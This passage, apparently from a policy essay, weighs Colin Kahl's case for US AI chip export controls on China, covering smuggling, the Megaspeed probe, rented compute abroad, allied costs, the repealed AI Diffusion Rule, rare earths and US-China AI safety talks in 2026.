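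Smuggling on this scale does not close the gap between the United States and China. A hundred thousand H100s amount to less than half a percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. They could matter more to a single laboratory, because the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips only a couple of years ago. But smuggled chips reach many buyers in small lots, and one Chinese company would struggle to gather that many in one place unnoticed.

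Small leaks defeat the controls' original aim of keeping advanced chips away from Chinese military research, though they need not undermine Kahl's argument about time. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan apiece, about $60,000. EconoTimes notes that the procurement notice does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from. Two cards are useless for training a frontier model, but they may be enough for a research group working on a weapon.

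### The dies from TSMC

Kahl's only specific remark about evasion concerns Huawei. He told Chivvis it was unclear whether any of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips contained logic dies made in China, and that the dies were "probably smuggled in from TSMC". He then assumed for the sake of argument that China had made them all, the assumption most favourable to Huawei.

Kahl had good reason to be suspicious. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order appeared to match it. The foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei since 2020, but a foundry works from a design file and a customer's name and may not know who will end up with the product. Kahl's doubt about "any" of the dies probably goes too far, because SMIC makes Ascend dies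 too.

If Huawei built many of its chips around Taiwanese dies, its sales figures made China's own chipmaking look better than it was, and the true gap was wider than Kahl described. That would strengthen his argument, but the dies also kept Huawei supplied with AI chips while SMIC improved its production, so the United States lost some of the time that the controls were meant to provide. Cutting off the Taiwanese dies now would achieve less than it would have in 2023, because SMIC can make enough dies and the limit is now memory. Smuggled memory is therefore more valuable to China than smuggled dies.

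### Megaspeed and rented chips

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet without bringing it into China. Until November 2026 US controls mostly applied to the physical export of chips, as Representative Michael Lawler complained when he introduced a bill to cover remote access. The South China Morning Post estimates the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad at about a million H100 equivalents in 2026, ten times Fist's figure for a year of smuggling.

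Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own data centres abroad. The 2023 rules already required licences for firms with a Chinese parent, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this covers the most advanced chips wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

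Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. That business was legal, but US officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

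No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information. They are still investigating the company and six other people. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with six other organisations in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion in a filing quoted by ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Elsewhere in the region, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

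A week before the listing, BIS issued its rule on remote access. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, ABC News reports. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

This rule could matter more to Kahl's argument than any smuggling case, because it covers the largest source of American compute still open to Chinese laboratories. It also fits awkwardly with the H200 licences. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in February, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), that reopening H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict cloud access sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. By November, ByteDance could hold a licence to buy 100,000 H200s, while a Malaysian company faced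 new restrictions on renting it similar chips.

The rule's effect will depend on how quickly BIS acts against data centres that break it. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the Entity List entry. That is about twice the lead in AI models that most recent estimates give the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted too late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

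## How does Kahl weigh allies, other countries and Beijing's reactions?

The two bottlenecks in Kahl's argument, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, come mostly from Dutch and South Korean companies. Yet Kahl has said little about the governments that regulate them. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, he groups Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and parts of Europe together once, as wealthy places that will attract massive AI investment because the supply chain depends on them. He doesn't discuss what these allies lose from the controls or how Washington should keep their support.

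### What the allies give up

American companies make only some of the tools in a chip factory. After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell Chinese foundries the kinds of etching and deposition tools that its American rivals could not. The Dutch company ASML could still sell them its best deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced DUV machines that September. Without these rules, the American controls would mainly have shifted orders from American toolmakers to Tokyo Electron and ASML.

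Allied companies have still kept a good deal of their Chinese business. ASML's sales in China more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, to about €10 billion, over a third of its total, while direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell. A stricter rule would therefore cost the Netherlands far more now than in 2022. TSMC gave up Huawei, then its second-largest customer, in 2020. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China and need American permission to bring in new tools.

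Allied governments also have narrower legal powers than Washington. Japan and the Netherlands can require licences for listed goods that leave their territory, and EU law lets a member state add controls on grounds of public security. But neither country has an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so neither can control what factories in third countries make with its technology. Washington exempts countries that have similar controls on tools, which rewards their cooperation but also threatens them with American controls if they stop cooperating.

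Trump's nominee to oversee export controls promised in July to work closely with allies, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* notes that the November rule on remote access also tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries. TSMC and Samsung will probably bear most of that cost. Kahl's estimate that China is years behind in chips assumes that allies will keep accepting such costs.

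### Who may buy American chips?

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip controls to most of the world. Officials call the spread of AI technology to other countries "diffusion", and the AI Diffusion Rule set out how much of it the United States would allow. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* describes its three tiers:

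- **Tier one:** the United States and 18 close allies, which could buy chips with few limits.
- **Tier two:** most other countries, which faced caps.
- **Tier three:** competitors and adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran, which stayed under the existing bans.

The standard cap for a tier-two country was about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies could exceed it if they met American security conditions, and governments could negotiate a higher limit. ByteDance was later cleared to buy H200s, twice as many chips as the standard cap allowed.

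The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all in tier one, but some other friends of the United States were not. Poland's digital minister said Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", and an Israeli official made a similar complaint. NYU DRI's *America's AI Strategy*, which quotes them both, objects that the same quota applied to India and Tuvalu and could push undecided countries towards China. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) also raises Poland's case and asks Trump to drop the quantity limits, which would have restricted Microsoft's own data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns instead that tier-two countries might join neither side and build a modest AI industry together, beyond American control.

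The caps would have affected fewer projects than these protests suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that most of the world's AI compute was already in the United States. It expected the rule mainly to hinder very large clusters in tier-two countries and to encourage more building at home.

The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It kept the older controls on China and other countries under arms embargoes. Another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a reasonable short-term response, but warned that it might shift the problems that had prompted the rule rather than solve them.

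Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay came out the same month as the rule. It calls for a global strategy that builds on Biden's work, but this does not commit him to tiers or caps, and his later remarks suggest that he doesn't miss them. In November 2025 he said Trump's policy put no barriers in the way of exporting American AI and chips, and he saw "a lot of goodness" in it. He gave the administration a B+ for its work on diffusion and on energy for data centres.

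### Nigeria and the limits of the market

Kahl objects to that policy because he thinks the market won't reach everyone. He expects companies to invest in countries with money and energy, such as Saudi Arabia, and in countries with very large populations. The poorest countries have too few paying customers, and many lack the power supply, roads and fibre-optic cable that a data centre needs. He says China offers them "AI in a box", which includes adequate models and chips, the data centre, the telecoms network and the electricity. The Chinese government subsidises such projects for geopolitical reasons.

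Kahl wants Washington to use public money to compete. The Export-Import Bank could lend to foreign buyers of American technology, and the Development Finance Corporation could invest directly in poorer countries. He also praises a Trump order that bundles American products into a complete AI stack (chips, data centres, cloud services and models) for foreign customers.

Chivvis asked why Americans should care whose AI Nigeria uses. Kahl replied that on current trends Nigeria would have 800 million people in 2100 and China 700 million, though he doubted the trends would last. He expects Africa's markets, minerals and sea lanes to matter more as its population grows. He also fears that Chinese AI will spread censorship and surveillance. A student who asks a Chinese model about the South China Sea, for example, may never learn that an international tribunal rejected China's claims in 2016. Chivvis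 objected that American AI could strengthen authoritarian governments too, and Kahl agreed.

Nigeria is an odd example of a neglected market, because Kahl also lists it with India and Brazil among the populous countries that companies will want to serve. Chad or Malawi would fit his argument better. But his broader worry has support. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) also predicts that infrastructure and financing will decide much of this contest, and reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. However, DeepSeek reached its users without building data centres in their countries, so development finance would do little to counter a free app like it.

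### Can the United States deny chips to China and promote them elsewhere?

The two policies partly support each other. As long as Huawei is short of memory, it has few AI chips to spare for Africa. So the memory controls hold back China's "AI in a box" as well as its frontier models, a benefit Kahl doesn't claim.

Diffusion and security conflict when a foreign customer passes its computing power on to China. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* argues that the two "pull in opposite directions". It quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling partner countries that American companies will build their AI infrastructure and then "it's yours". But a government that fully controls a data centre also decides who may rent it.

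Countries that attract investment can also pose a high risk of diversion, as two of Kahl's own examples show. In November 2025 he named Brazil and Indonesia among the countries where he expected the most investment. A year later BIS put both on its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to both. Its repeal left officials to deal with the same risk later and country by country, much as the Carnegie Endowment had warned.

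American cloud companies could ease the conflict by running the data centres themselves, since they can check who is renting and cut off suspicious customers. This would fit Kahl's hope that the world will use American models in data centres built by American companies, but host countries would get less of the independence that Kratsios promised them.

### Rare earths as a counterweight

China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. When Washington let H20 sales resume that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly treated the chip control as something to trade, saying the decision was part of the negotiations over rare earths. Nvidia had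 also lobbied hard for the decision, so China's pressure may not have been decisive.

China announced broader rare-earth controls in October 2025 and then delayed them as part of a one-year trade truce. In May 2026 it promised to address American shortages, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that US officials were still complaining in September of late deliveries. The two sides have extended the truce only to 10 January 2027.

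Kahl mentions critical minerals in the interview only as one reason why Africa matters. This is a gap in his case, because he wants strict enforcement and China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 that year. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

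### Do the controls stand in the way of talks?

Kahl wants the United States and China to cooperate on a few catastrophic risks from AI while they compete on everything else. He cites two Cold War precedents, the American and Soviet campaign against smallpox and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Kahl and Mitre suggest starting by exchanging information about AI incidents and good safety practice. Kahl thinks China has its own reasons to take part, since a Communist Party "obsessed with control" does not want AI to escape its control.

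The Biden administration repeatedly proposed such talks, Kahl says, but Chinese officials treated talking as a favour to the United States and asked for something in return. In his paraphrase, they would discuss AI and strategic stability (how to keep a crisis from turning into nuclear war) "only if you lift the export controls". They also linked talks on AI and nuclear security to an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kahl calls this his impression and recommends asking officials who were in the room, such as Jake Sullivan. The main result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Kahl says reaching that agreement took years, and he understands that Xi agreed partly as a parting favour to Biden.

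Critics of the controls blame Washington for much of this. They argue that a government the United States is openly trying to hold back will suspect that American proposals on AI safety serve the same purpose. Some Chinese commentary supports their argument. Asia Times reports that before the September 2026 summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

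Kahl replies that the two sides don't need to trust each other if they face the same danger, as the Cold War examples show. The nuclear agreement also supports his case, because China accepted it while the chip controls were in force. Other defenders of the controls go further. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many China hawks as arguing that the United States can slow its own AI development for safety's sake only if the controls slow China too. Kahl can't fully adopt that argument, because he doubts that either country will slow down.

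US-China talks on AI have advanced since November 2025, when Kahl saw "zero appetite" for them in the Trump administration but thought a trade deal might open the way. In Beijing the following May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This resembles what Kahl and Mitre had proposed. But Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Kratsios also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

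Events in November were a better test of whether the controls prevent cooperation. BIS restricted remote access on 16 November, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting despite the new friction over chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement he described, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), goes beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but he said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only major operations. The difference matters for the partly autonomous drones in US plans to defend Taiwan.

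So China has kept talking while the United States tightened its controls, and in 2026 it did not make lifting them a firm condition for talks. But Washington had already loosened some of them by licensing the H200, which may have made Beijing more willing to talk. The agreements so far also require little of either side.
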